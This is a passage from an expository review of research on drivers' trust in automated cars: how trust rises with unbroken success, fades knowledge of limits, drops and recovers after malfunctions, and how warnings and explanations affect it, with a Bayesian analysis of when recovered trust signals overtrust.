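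Ullrich and colleagues tested how people respond to a record of reliable performance. They asked 110 participants to imagine a 28-day safari while a robot fed their cat at home. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth. The cat would die if the participant went on an excursion each day instead of checking.

| | Average trust (0 to 10) | Average number of checks |
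|---|---|---|
| Before the trip | 5.0 | |
| Week 1 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Week 2 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| Week 3 | 7.8 | 2.3 |

Of the 110 cats, 64 died. Participants found out whether the robot had fed the cat only when they checked, so by the end of the third week they had seen it succeed only about eight times on average. Their trust kept rising even though they were collecting less and less evidence. This experiment illustrates why Inagaki and Itoh think a description of a driver's overtrust should cover, among other things, "chances of observation".

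Ullrich and colleagues believe this pattern is general. Most tasks are roughly average in difficulty and most machines can handle them, so people see one success after another, and their trust "inevitably" rises until it exceeds what the machine can do. They then start using the machine in unsuitable situations, such as on a winding mountain road, where it is more likely to fail.

"Inevitably" is too strong, since a person's trust could level off at the right point, or stay too low if the machine is very good. The experiment can't settle the matter because the researchers decided in advance that the robot would fail, so it had no real failure rate for participants to underestimate. Someone who relaxed after eight successful checks was not obviously unreasonable. No real cat was at risk, although participants said they had behaved much as they would in reality.

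What participants learned about the robot beforehand affected their trust less after they had used it for a week. Before the trip, those who had watched a video of it preparing food successfully rated their trust at 6.5 on average, and those who had watched it fail rated theirs at 3.5. After the week, the averages were 7.6 and 6.8. Whether customer reviews were good or bad made a smaller difference at first and none by the end of the week. Neither the video nor the reviews significantly affected how often people checked or how many cats died.

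### Forgetting the manual

Similarly, a driver's knowledge of her car's limits can fade. In the road study described earlier, *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015), 15 drivers tended to forget limits of adaptive cruise control that they had read about but never encountered. Their trust followed the power law of learning, with large changes at first and ever smaller ones later, and stabilized after only 185 km, or three and a half hours of driving.

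Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, adds a simulator experiment with 51 drivers. They all drove the same 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks, using the same cruise control system, but he gave them different descriptions of the system. One group read a correct description, another read an idealized one that left out the system's problems, and a third read about extra problems that never occurred. After using the system, all three groups understood it in a way that was closer to the correct description.

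The drivers who were given an overly negative description of the system gradually forgot the problems they never encountered. They did a visual task while driving, and Beggiato treated a slower pace on it as a sign that they were expecting trouble on the road. By the second drive, they were already less alert to the problems that had not occurred.

These drivers were right to forget the problems, which did not exist, but the drivers on the real road forgot limits that did. A driver cannot tell from experience alone which case she is in. If the manual warns that the car may not detect motorcycles at the edge of the lane, and she never meets one there, the warning will seem as unnecessary as an invented one. Forgetting it is a sensible response to her experience, but it leaves her underestimating the risk.

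As drivers gain experience, they can retain what they know about a system's limits and become more confident in that knowledge. Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, followed 37 people for six months after they bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. Their average score on questions about the system's limits rose from 57.5% to 65.9%, although the rise could have been due to chance. Most of the questions were true or false, so a driver who guessed would get about half of those right. The participants' confidence in their answers rose more clearly, from 70.6% to 84.1%.

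Differences in what drivers knew at the start and where they drove help reconcile the two studies. The drivers in Beggiato and colleagues' study read the manual first and then repeated one route, so they had a lot to forget and few new situations to learn from. The new owners started with patchier knowledge and drove wherever they needed to go.

The averages also hide a worrying group of 12 owners who knew relatively little but felt sure of their answers. Carney and colleagues identified them by sorting the owners by final score and confidence. Over the six months, their scores fell by 3.6 percentage points while their confidence rose by 18.5. Sorting people by their final results exaggerates such contrasts, because anyone who happened to do badly on the last test is more likely to land in a weak group. Still, a third of the owners finished with more confidence than their knowledge justified.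 Quiz scores are an imperfect guide to behaviour, however. When 27 of the owners later drove in a simulator, their scores did not predict how quickly they responded to situations the system couldn't handle.

If unbroken success makes drivers less vigilant, a car that makes occasional visible mistakes may give its driver a more accurate sense of the risk. Several of the FSD users interviewed for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* described unexpected manoeuvres as "wake-up calls", and one said they "never fully trust it" after the car behaved unpredictably at familiar junctions. As cars improve, drivers will get fewer such reminders. *Trust in automated vehicles* predicts that drivers' misconceptions will increase as systems become more reliable and work in more places.

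### From a low estimate to risky behaviour

A driver can underestimate a risk and still behave safely, as the colleague who gets carsick does. In *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system*, Liu and Hiraoka (2018) try to explain why drivers who underestimate a risk often don't behave safely. They combine trust with risk homeostasis, the psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory that people accept a certain level of risk and adjust their behaviour to keep the risk they feel close to that level.

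In Liu and Hiraoka's model, a driver builds a mental model of the automation by using it. Her trust rises or falls depending on how what the car does compares with what she expected. She then estimates the current risk from her trust, the hazards she can see and her opinion of her own driving skill. She becomes more careful if this estimate is higher than the risk she accepts, and less careful if it is lower, for instance by looking at her tablet for longer. Her behaviour affects what happens next, and the process repeats.

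The model implies that misjudging risk can be very dangerous. In the earlier invented example, the driver's estimate was a hundred times too low. If she looks away more and more until the risk she feels matches the risk she accepts, her actual risk will be a hundred times what she accepts. Overrating her own skill would have a similar effect.

Risk homeostasis also applies to drivers who judge the risk correctly. Suppose a manufacturer makes a car ten times more reliable and its driver knows this. On a strict reading of the theory, she will drive less carefully until she is in as much danger as before. She would not be overtrusting the car, because she knows the risk and accepts it. Few safety improvements would be worthwhile if everyone compensated fully, but people may well compensate in part. Itoh cites research suggesting that how much drivers adapt to such systems depends on their driving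 style.

Liu and Hiraoka's paper is purely theoretical. *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system* (Liu, Hiraoka and Tanaka, 2019) tested part of the model with 13 drivers in a simulator, although equipment problems left usable data from only ten. Drivers continuously reported their trust in adaptive cruise control with two paddles on the steering wheel. Pressing neither meant complete trust, one meant moderate trust, and both meant complete distrust. The system handled everything for almost an hour. Then a large trailer ahead swerved to avoid a stopped vehicle, a situation the system could not handle.

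Five of the ten drivers crashed. Among the nine who braked before any collision, those who reported more trust during the event braked later (correlation 0.75). One driver who braked late trusted the system more than two of those who crashed did, but she avoided a collision by braking hard, and stopped less than half a metre from the vehicle.

These results support the link between trust and late intervention, but the sample is tiny and the measure of trust is flawed. Drivers had to press a paddle to report doubt, so someone too surprised or too busy to press it counted as trusting the car completely. Surprise could also have delayed their braking and so produced part of the correlation.

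The researchers did not test risk homeostasis itself. That would have required measuring how much risk each driver felt and was willing to accept, then checking whether drivers changed their behaviour to bring the two together. The closest they came was an observation about two very cautious drivers, who kept their feet on the pedals when they trusted the system but sometimes moved them away when they didn't. Liu and colleagues suggest that these drivers may have been balancing mental and physical readiness, relaxing one only when the other was high, but say this idea needs further verification.

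### The part played by emotions

A driver may experience perceived risk mainly as a feeling, although Liu and Hiraoka's model treats it much like a calculation. Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025), in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust*, studied how risk information, errors and emotions affect trust. Seventy participants watched videos of two real rides in automated cars. One ride went smoothly. In the other, the car could not get through roadworks, received incorrect guidance from its remote support team and did not clearly explain why it needed help.

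Before the rides, some participants learned that automated cars had 9.1 accidents per million miles, against 4.1 for cars with human drivers. Others heard that human error causes 94% of serious crashes, and a third group received no information about risk. The information had a large effect on trust at first, but the effect didn't last. After each ride, the three groups' average trust differed by less than 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and they did not differ significantly in how risky they thought the ride was. The car's performance affected trust far more. Trust was about 1.8 points higher after the smooth ride than after the one with errors.

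Participants also rated 19 emotions, which the researchers grouped into confidence, hostility, anxiety and loneliness. They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect of performance on trust passed through each group. Confidence accounted for 46.7% of the effect, anxiety for 17.7% and hostility for 11.3%. Loneliness played no significant part. The researchers analysed each group separately, so these shares may overlap and can't simply be added.

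The effect of the accident figures faded, as did that of the customer reviews in the safari experiment. In both cases, people's own impressions soon outweighed what they had learned from others, even though a single smooth ride is much weaker evidence about safety than an accident rate based on millions of miles. People do still take risk into account. Ebinger and colleagues' drivers, for example, trusted the car less when they could see heavy rain and feel the car swerve. A statistic may have little influence because it gives drivers nothing to see or feel during the ride.

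The figures for emotions need more caution. The participants were mostly students and young adults, who watched the rides on a desktop screen and were never in danger. They rated their emotions and trust together after each video, so the study can't show that the emotions came first. Confidence is also hard to separate from trust, because the researchers measured it partly by asking how "confident" and "secure" people felt. Someone who feels secure in an automated car may already trust it, so the largest of the three percentages may partly reflect overlap between the two measures.

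## What happens to trust after the car fails?

When a car fails, the driver's trust in it usually drops at once. If the car then drives well, trust tends to rise again, sometimes within minutes. In several experiments, trust recovered after one or two failures that hurt nobody, but in others it was still lower than before the failures when the experiment ended. The number and severity of the failures seem to matter, as do whether the car gives a warning and whether the driver knows beforehand why it might fail.

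In the equation given earlier, dT/dt = (E − T)/τ, a failure lowers E, the level of trust that the driver's experience supports, so her trust T starts to fall. When the car drives well again, E rises and T follows. But the equation doesn't specify how far E recovers. One driver may soon dismiss a sudden stop as a fluke, while another may treat it as lasting evidence about the car.

### One malfunction on the motorway

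Psychologists at Ulm University in Germany used a driving simulator to study how a single malfunction affects trust in an automated car. Their 31 participants, aged 24 on average, travelled along a motorway in a Level 3 car that could overtake by itself. They played Tetris on a tablet and could win a prize for a high score, but an accident or traffic violation would reset the score to zero. The researchers paused the simulation after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres to ask participants about their trust.

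About halfway through, the car malfunctioned for 16 of the participants. It gave a visual and audible alert, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. These participants then drove by hand for a short time before the automation took over again. The other 15 had no malfunction.

| Average trust (1 to 7) | With a malfunction | Without a malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Third rating, before the malfunction | 5.69 | 5.33 |
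| Fourth rating, just after it | 5.06 | 5.22 |
| Fifth rating | 5.74 | 5.49 |
| Seventh rating | 5.99 | 5.72 |

The malfunction lowered trust by 0.63 points, but trust had recovered by the next rating. It then kept rising, as it did among people whose car never failed. People who experienced the malfunction ended with slightly higher trust than the others, but they had started higher, and the final difference could easily be due to chance.

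This failure was mild, since the car brought itself to a safe stop and every participant had already seen it do so once during practice. The researchers suggest that a harmless malfunction may even help trust in the long run, because it shows drivers what at least one kind of failure looks like, which they might otherwise worry about.

Part of the drop may also have come from the questionnaire. The fourth rating used a longer set of questions than the ratings around it, and trust dipped slightly at that point even without a malfunction. The researchers think answering more questions may have made people more critical. With only about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small, lasting loss of trust.

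### Two long swerves

The failures in Ebinger and colleagues' experiment were more alarming. Their forty participants first completed a sunny drive and a rainy one, and trusted the car much less in the rain. On a third drive, the car twice swerved far into the next lane for about 20 seconds. This happened roughly 4 and 9 km into the 33 km route for half of the participants, and at about 22 and 27 km for the rest.

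Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had expected early failures to reduce trust more, because a driver who is still learning how a car works is less able to explain what went wrong.

Previous studies of other kinds of automation had disagreed about whether early or late failures lower trust more, and Ebinger and colleagues think the studies' methods caused the disagreement. One study asked about trust only at the end, when a late failure was still fresh in people's minds. Another added up ratings from the whole session, so an early failure left more time to collect low ratings. Ebinger and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each driver's ratings just before and just after the failure.

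The 20 drivers whose car failed early had more than ten minutes of trouble-free driving after the second swerve. Their trust was already rising ten seconds after that swerve ended. It kept rising until the sixth of the drive's eight ratings, by which time it had recovered. Each rating was the answer to a single spoken question, which is quick to ask but can't show why trust changed.

These drivers also watched the road more after the first failure, but their monitoring soon returned to its starting level. Ebinger and colleagues had expected it to fall slowly as trust slowly returned, but it seems to have fallen about as quickly as it had risen. Some drivers may therefore have gone back to their videos while they still had doubts about the car. The researchers caution that their data can't settle this, because they measured monitoring in one-minute blocks, which could hide a difference of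 several seconds.

There were two failures, so the experiment can't show how trust would have recovered after only the first. The results also may not apply to a car that someone owns, because the researchers told participants that each drive used a different version of the system. They did this so that people would not treat the three drives as one long trip, in which an "early" failure would have come in the middle. Participants who believed they were using a new version were judging a system they had known for only a few minutes. An owner with years of good experience might dismiss a swerve more readily, or find it more shocking.

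### A recovery that stopped short

Mishler (2019), in *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?*, found that trust recovered only partially. He asked 122 students to complete seven short simulated drives and answer 24 trust questions after each. They had to keep their hands on the wheel and their feet on the pedals, as in a Level 2 car. On the fourth drive, roadworks blocked the lane. The car steered around the roadworks for some students, beeped to request a takeover about six seconds before impact for others, and drove straight on without warning for the rest. The other six drives went perfectly for everyone.

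In *The Rise, Fall, and Repair of Trust for Automated Driving Systems*, Mishler and Chen (2020) asked about trust after every drive because many experiments measure it only at the beginning and the end, and so can't show whether it rose, fell or recovered in between.

Of the 42 students who received no warning, 26 crashed, compared with one of the 42 who received a takeover request. Trust had risen over the first three drives, but it fell after the fourth in both of these groups. It then rose again, mainly on the fifth drive, but levelled off below its earlier peak and ended roughly where it had been after the practice session.

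The students whose car had failed without warning also rated the last three drives as more difficult than did students whose car had never failed, even though the drives were identical. They may have been judging the roads by how well they expected the car to handle them.

The evidence that the loss of trust lasted is weaker than it first appears. Mishler's main statistical comparison between the groups covers the fourth to seventh drives together, so it doesn't separate the initial drop from any lasting loss. When he analysed the recovery, he also combined the students who received a takeover request with those who didn't, so his results can't show whether people who crashed regained less trust than people who steered around the roadworks in time.

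### Does it matter whether the car reaches a limit or malfunctions?

Drivers may not distinguish, as an engineer would, between a car that requests a takeover because it has reached a system limit and one that breaks down. In Mishler's experiment, a takeover request and a silent failure lowered trust by amounts that did not clearly differ, even though the request allowed almost everyone to avoid a crash. The drop looked somewhat larger after the silent failure, and Mishler warns against concluding that the two had the same effect. He suggests that a driver who doesn't know why the car is beeping may assume that something has gone wrong with it.

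Some earlier studies found no loss of trust after takeover requests. Mishler points out that participants in those studies experienced three requests before they answered the final trust questions, and continued driving after at least some of the requests. A temporary drop in trust could have disappeared by then.

The Ulm experiment supports this explanation, at least for the first request. A takeover request before the malfunction lowered trust, but trust returned to about its previous level after the next overtaking manoeuvre. Trust did not recover after a second request near the end of the experiment. It fell from 5.72 to 5.12 and then to 5.02 among people whose car had not malfunctioned, and from 5.99 to 5.80 and then to 5.50 among those whose car had.

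Repeated takeover requests might do lasting damage to trust, but the evidence here is weak. The researchers took only one more rating after the automation resumed driving, and they used the longer questionnaire for it. In their next experiment, which had no takeover requests, all four groups gave a lower rating on the longer questionnaire at the end than on the short one just before it. The drop after the second request was probably real, since it also appeared on the short questionnaire, but the failure to recover may partly reflect the switch to the longer one.

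*Developing human-machine trust* (Lee, Abe et al., 2021) directly compared limits and malfunctions. The study gave 56 drivers either detailed or less detailed information about a simulated Level 2 car, which later reached a limit or malfunctioned. The drivers rated their trust six times. Trust grew with experience regardless of how detailed the information was, fell after the failure, and returned once the car had driven without errors.

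In the thesis *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, which includes this experiment, Lee (2020) concludes that people probably care more about whether a failure involves a critical risk than about its type. This makes sense because a driver whose car stops steering on a bend has to grab the wheel whether the cause is a broken camera or a bend that the engineers never planned for.

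Lee and colleagues also examined three beliefs behind the trust ratings, which Bonnie Muir had proposed. Predictability is how consistently the car behaves, dependability is how far a driver can count on it, and faith is her belief that it will handle situations she has not yet seen. Dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. After the failure and the error-free driving that followed, the second-best predictor was predictability for drivers with detailed information and faith for the others. Two drivers may therefore regain the same level of trust for different reasons, one because she has learned how the car behaves and the other because she believes it will handle new situations.

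### Repeated failures

Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, studied how successive failures affect trust. In each of three sessions, 42 students watched 30 short videos of a simulated automated car meeting hazards such as a broken-down lorry. In the first ten videos, the car always succeeded for half of the students and always failed for the rest. It then failed in one, four or six of the remaining 20, in random order. The students rated their trust after each of these 20 videos.

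The researchers compared ratings before, during and after each run of failures. The random order produced 236 single failures, 58 pairs and 13 runs of three. In runs of every length, trust fell sharply when the car failed and rose again at the next success. The rise was statistically clear except after runs of three among students who had started with ten failures, where there were only five such runs.

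After ten failures in a row, average trust was below 2 on a seven-point scale, but it rose to between 3.3 and 3.9 after the next video and settled by about the fourth. Among students who had begun with ten successes, trust settled by about the second video, so it seems to have fallen more quickly than it rose.

These quick recoveries are weak evidence of trust in the car as a whole. The questions were about situational trust, the trust a person has at one moment, and some were only about how the car had just performed, such as whether it had reacted appropriately. A student who sees the car crash and then sees it avoid a lorry should give a better answer the second time, even if she still distrusts the car overall.

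As a rough measure of behaviour, Ayoub and colleagues also asked students midway through each video whether they would take over, before they saw what the car did. During the last 20 videos, those who had started with ten failures still made the right choice less often than those who had started with ten successes, even though their ratings had adapted to the car's new record.

*Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust* (Chen and Liu, 2025) reports a more lasting loss of trust. Sixty people who had never used an automated car each completed six 18-minute drives in a simulator, with 15 events per drive. The car was supposed to request a takeover when there was an obstacle it could not identify and stay silent when the road was clear. Its errors were misses (no warning of an obstacle) on some drives and false alarms on others. It responded correctly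 to 93%, 80% or 60% of the events, making one, three or six errors per drive.

When the car was 80% or 60% reliable, people trusted it less if its errors were misses than if they were false alarms. A miss also made them about 0.41 seconds slower to respond the next time they had to take over, while a false alarm had no clear effect. Half of the participants searched for a letter on a tablet while the car drove, and at these two levels of reliability they trusted it less than the people who just watched. This seems reasonable, since a missed obstacle is more dangerous for someone looking at a screen.

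Chen and Liu say that accurate warnings after the errors improved trust slightly, but that it "never fully recovered" to the levels they saw with high reliability. They compare unreliable drives with more reliable ones, not a driver's trust before and after her car's first error. They also publish no ratings for individual events, so readers can't work out how much trust people regained.

Drivers also had little time to regain trust. The car always responded correctly to the first three events and the last three, so all its errors fell between the fourth and the twelfth. On the least reliable drives, it got six of those nine middle events wrong and then performed well for about three minutes. It would be surprising if that restored a driver's trust, whether or not it should.

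Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, also found that people trust an unreliable car less. They divided 30 people into three groups and gave them advice from a simulated car as it approached a foggy junction. The advice was right every time for the first group, three-quarters of the time for the second and half the time for the third. The groups' average trust ratings were 4.05, 3.40 and 3.09, respectively, on a five-point scale.

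This experiment can't show whether trust recovers, because the researchers told participants before each of the 16 trials that the system came from a different supplier. If people believed this, an error in one trial gave them no reason to distrust the car in the next. Trust still varied with the system's reliability, perhaps because each trial began with a short description of how likely the system was to succeed.

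Li and colleagues report slightly higher trust in situations that could produce a false alarm (3.57) than in those that could produce a miss (3.46). This agrees with Chen and Liu's result but adds little to it. Li and colleagues give the same test statistic for this difference, which they call significant, and for the effect of positive or negative wording, which they call non-significant, so at least one of the two results must be misreported.

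People followed the car's advice 100%, 76% and 52% of the time in the three groups, close to how often it was right. But participants could see the junction for themselves, and they chose correctly in 98% of trials. Anyone who is right that often will agree with the advice about as often as the advice is right, however much they trust it, so the match doesn't show that their trust was well calibrated.

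### Warnings

In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how much a warning helps drivers when an automated car fails. In training, participants watched a simulated Level 3 car stay at least seven seconds behind the vehicle ahead. They then completed four drives of about five minutes each, and on every drive the car began to tailgate, cutting the gap to three and a half seconds. On only two of the four drives, a message told the driver to brake when the gap became too small. The analysis covers the 50 people whose sessions ran properly.

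Average trust was 4.66 on a seven-point scale after drives with a warning and 3.90 after drives without one. Heavy traffic lowered trust from 4.96 to 4.35 when there was a warning, but made no difference when there was none. Drivers may already have been so unhappy with a car that tailgated without a warning that the traffic hardly mattered.

Trust in automated driving generally fell sharply over the session. The share of participants who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated car fell from 74% to 28%, and the share who thought automation safer than driving by hand fell from 58% to 24%. Participants' confidence that they could take back control changed much less.

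Participants in this experiment had no chance to regain trust, because the car tailgated on every drive and they answered the final questionnaire right after the last drive. The results show how much trust people can lose after four failures, but not how long the loss would last.

Warnings made a clear difference to trust in Correa-Jullian and colleagues' study, but Mishler found no clear difference between students who received a takeover request and those who did not. The designs may explain this, because each of Correa-Jullian and colleagues' participants experienced the car with and without warnings and could compare the two, while each of Mishler's students experienced only one kind of failure. The studies also asked different questions. Correa-Jullian and colleagues' measure of trust included how well people understood the system, and a message on the screen makes a car easier to understand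 even if it doesn't improve the driving.

The timing of a warning may also matter. *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving* (2023) reports that drivers trusted a system more when a message preceded the takeover request than when the request came alone.

### Explaining failures beforehand

The Ulm researchers' second experiment tested whether an explanation could prevent the loss of trust altogether. They divided 47 people into four groups. Before driving, two groups learned that bright reflections, for example from the white side of a lorry, could interfere with the car's sensors and cause it to stop. They also learned how it would stop and practised the situation once. The other two groups heard only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned. During the main drive, the car malfunctioned for one group from each pair.

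Among people who had not received the explanation, average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 after the malfunction, then recovered to 5.55 at the next rating. Among those who had received it, trust barely changed, going from 5.75 to 5.67 and then 5.83. By the end of the drive, both groups averaged about 5.9 or slightly above. Hearing about possible malfunctions did not noticeably lower trust before the main drive, when the average was 5.19 among people with the explanation and 5.33 among those without it.

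A likely reason is that informed drivers learned little from the malfunction. A driver who already expects the car to stop occasionally because of glare has allowed for this in her opinion of the car, so she has less reason to change that opinion when it happens than a driver who had never considered the possibility.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the practice, since the informed groups had both. But in the first Ulm experiment, everyone had practised a malfunction without learning its cause, and trust still fell when the car malfunctioned again. That suggests the explanation accounts for at least part of the effect.

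The evidence is modest because only 23 people in the second experiment experienced the malfunction during the main drive. The researchers found a significant drop in trust only in the group without an explanation, but they did not test whether the change in trust differed between the two groups. In groups this small, a few unusual people could produce such a pattern.

### What makes a loss of trust last?

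The evidence is stronger for some of the four conditions than for others. Correa-Jullian and colleagues varied warnings within one experiment, and the Ulm researchers varied explanations, so there is direct evidence that both affect how much trust people lose. Neither experiment shows that warnings or explanations affect how long the loss lasts. In the Ulm experiment, people who got no explanation also regained their trust.

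The number of failures most plausibly explains why some losses of trust last. Trust recovered after one malfunction at Ulm and after two swerves in Ebinger and colleagues' experiment, but not after the repeated errors in Chen and Liu's. A driver can put a single failure down to bad luck, but six in nine minutes look like the car's normal driving. However, Chen and Liu's participants also had much less time afterwards in which the car drove well, so the number of errors may not fully explain the difference.

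Trust does not always recover fully after more good driving. Mishler's students had three perfect drives after the failure, totaling at least 15 minutes. That is longer than Ebinger and colleagues' drivers had after their second swerve, yet the students' trust stayed below its peak. Part of the reason may be that the students answered 24 questions about the system as a whole, while the drivers said how much they trusted it at that moment.

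The severity of the consequences could also explain the contrast. Most of Mishler's unwarned students crashed, whereas the car at Ulm parked itself safely. But students who received a takeover request also lost trust, even though nearly all of them avoided the roadworks. The most direct test of whether severity matters would be to give people the same failure with different consequences, such as a near miss for some and a crash for others, but none of these experiments did so.

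Almost all of these results also come from sessions lasting a few hours at most, sometimes spread over several days. *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving* followed people for longer and found that their trust rose while they were using the system. Four months later it had dropped, but it was still higher than before the experiment. Trust that returns within ten minutes of a swerve may therefore be quite different by the driver's next motorway trip.

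## When does recovered trust point to overtrust?

A driver whose trust returns within minutes of a swerve may be judging her car correctly, or she may have stopped counting the swerve as evidence. The Ulm researchers and Ebinger and colleagues take the first view, describing recovery as recalibration, in which trust falls and rises with the car's performance. Ebinger and colleagues treat the recovery period as a drawback, because a wary driver uses the automation less and, in their view, gets less of its safety benefit.

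Because overtrust means estimating risk as too low, trust that recovers fully after a failure may be a sign of it. A failure is evidence that the car fails more often than the driver thought. A few minutes without trouble are only weak evidence to the contrary, because even a car with a serious fault drives well most of the time. A driver whose trust still returns to its old level may have discounted the failure, and may now underestimate the risk.

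This is an inference from the definition, and researchers who study automated cars do not seem to have drawn it. *A theoretical conceptualization for overtrust* describes overtrust as a mismatch between trust and the true risk, and breaks it down with an equation for risk. Applying this general idea to a driver after a swerve requires knowing how quickly her trust should return.

### How much clean driving offsets a failure?

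Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer if the car fails at a constant rate. Suppose that every kilometre carries the same unknown probability of a failure. A beta distribution can represent the driver's opinion about that probability. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and she reasons as if she had already seen *a* failures and *b* clean kilometres. The failure rate she expects is

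a / (a + b)

After one failure and *n* further clean kilometres, it becomes

(a + 1) / (a + b + 1 + n)

Her estimate returns to its starting value when these two expressions are equal, at n = b/a. After two failures, she needs twice that distance.

A driver who expected one failure per 1,000 km therefore needs 999 failure-free kilometres to offset one failure, and 1,998 to offset two. After the 999 km, her new evidence is one failure in 1,000 km, which is the rate she expected, so she has no reason to think the car is less reliable than she did before.

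The required distance doesn't depend on how firm her opinion was. Firmness affects only how far her estimate moves in the meantime. The table compares three drivers who all expected one failure per 1,000 km, but whose opinions carry as much weight as 10, 1,000 and 100,000 km of experience.

| Weight of earlier opinion | Expected rate just after a failure | After 23 clean km | After 999 clean km |
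|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 1 in 11 km | 1 in 34 km | 1 in 1,000 km |
| 1,000 km | 1 in 500 km | 1 in 512 km | 1 in 1,000 km |
| 100,000 km | 1 in 990 km | 1 in 990 km | 1 in 1,000 km |

Ebinger and colleagues' early-failure drivers covered about 23 km after their second swerve. Their whole drive was 33 km and the one at Ulm was 37 km, so neither came close to 999 km. The driver with the firmest opinion hardly changes it, so she has almost no trust to regain. The one with the weakest opinion loses a lot of trust and soon regains much of it, but after 23 km she still expects failures about 30 times as often as she did at first. If ratings followed these estimates, none of the three would report the large loss of trust and complete recovery that Ebinger and colleagues' drivers reported.

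The result is very different for a driver who expected less of the car. If she thought it would fail every 10 km, nine kilometres without a failure offset one failure, and 18 offset two. Ebinger and colleagues' drivers may have had similarly low expectations, because they had just finished the rainy drive, in which the car drifted about once every 8 km. Those drifts were much milder than the later swerves, and the researchers said that the next drive used a different version of the system. But a driver who expected similar trouble again could reasonably have trusted the car as much as before by the end of the drive.

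*Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) reports an experiment on how people react to deliberate errors by robots that help with bathing and feeding. Participants could watch the robot but not influence it. Among younger adults, trust in the bathing robot fell when the errors began, then returned to its starting level while the errors continued. The beta calculation can't justify this pattern. If these participants had expected errors at that rate, their trust should not have fallen, and if they had not, each new error should have lowered it further. Their trust in the feeding robot fell and did not recover. Perhaps they learned that the bathing errors did no harm. The calculation ignores harm because it covers only how often a machine fails.

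### Other reasons for trust to return

The calculation also assumes that the cause of the failure is still there. If a wet leaf covers a camera and then blows away, the driver can sensibly go back to her old estimate at once. At Ulm, participants drove by hand after the malfunction until the car indicated that the automation was available again, which they may have taken as a sign that the fault had cleared. In Ebinger and colleagues' study, the early swerves happened 4.33 and 9.39 km into the route, at the same two points where the car had first drifted in the rain. An observant driver could have blamed those stretches of road and relaxed after passing them.

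Knowing what caused a failure does not stop it from happening again, though. A driver who learns that low sun blinds the camera should trust the car again when it is cloudy and be wary on the next bright evening. If her trust returns in all conditions, she overtrusts the car in low sun, even though she can explain what went wrong.

She may also have learned that failures do less damage than she feared. If a malfunction doubles her estimate of how often the car fails but, by ending safely, halves her estimate of the damage each failure does, her estimate of the risk is unchanged. This explanation fits the harmless Ulm malfunction well but the swerves poorly. At 130 km/h, a car covers more than 700 metres in 20 seconds. The simulated traffic kept to the right-hand lane, so the car swerved into an empty lane. A driver who concluded that swerves are harmless would have underestimated the damage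 they could do if another car were in that lane.

In other cases, the driver's trust was too low to begin with. If she expects a failure every 100 km and the car fails every 10,000 km, she can regain all her earlier trust and still overestimate the failure rate by a factor of 100. This is quite possible for the people in these experiments, most of whom were new to automated driving.

We can avoid this problem by comparing drivers whose car failed with drivers whose car didn't. If two drivers start with the same opinion and cover the same distance, the one who sees a failure should finish with an estimate of the failure rate that is (a + 1)/a times as high as the other's. Her estimate should be twice as high if *a* is 1, but only 1% higher if *a* is 100. At Ulm, the people who experienced the malfunction finished no less trusting than the others. This is the best evidence in either experiment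 that drivers discounted a failure, but it is weak because the groups were small. Everyone had also already seen one malfunction during practice, so another should have changed their opinions less.

After steering out of a swerve, a driver thinks that the car fails more often but that she is more likely to prevent a crash when it does, so her estimate of the overall risk may stay the same. Whether her greater confidence in herself is justified depends on what she was doing when the car swerved. If she was looking up, she has learned little about how she would cope while watching a video. Ebinger and colleagues noticed that drivers had to pause their video by hand, before or after they reacted, and that this made it harder for them to detect the error and respond.

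Finally, a trust rating is not a probability, so it can recover completely while the driver's estimate of the failure rate stays higher than before. For example, a driver who used to expect a failure every 1,000 km and now expects one every 500 km may still rate her trust "at the moment" as 6 out of 7 on a clear road.

In the Ulm study, the failure was mild and seemed to have been fixed, which could easily explain all of the recovery in trust. Ebinger and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way, because the swerves were dangerous and nobody told the drivers what had caused them. The best argument that those drivers were not overtrusting is probably that they had expected trouble from the start.

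### When an explanation prevents the loss of trust

In the second Ulm experiment, people who had heard about glare beforehand lost almost no trust when the car stopped. Their trust was well calibrated if the explanation led them to expect a stop about every 40 km, roughly the length of the drive.

However, the researchers told people why the car might stop, but not how often. If the explanation had made people expect many more stops, it should also have lowered their trust before the drive, but it didn't noticeably. They may instead have concluded that a stop was harmless, especially as they had practised one. That would be a reasonable belief about this particular malfunction.

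An explanation could also sustain overtrust by giving the driver an excuse for the car's later failures. A driver who has been told about glare may blame it for every stop, including one caused by a failing computer. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated an emergency in which a robot directed participants one way while a crowd of animated characters went another. Participants were more likely to follow the robot if it gave an explanation, even an uninformative one. The experiment tested obedience to directions rather than trust after a malfunction, so it shows only that such an effect is plausible in a car.

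Researchers could separate the two possibilities by giving some drivers an accurate explanation and others an empty one, such as "the system sometimes needs to stop". If both explanations protected trust equally well, the content of the accurate one would not be what mattered. Researchers could also make the car fail in a way the explanation doesn't cover, such as stopping in a dark tunnel after a warning about glare. A well-calibrated driver should then lose trust.

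### Following a robot that has just failed

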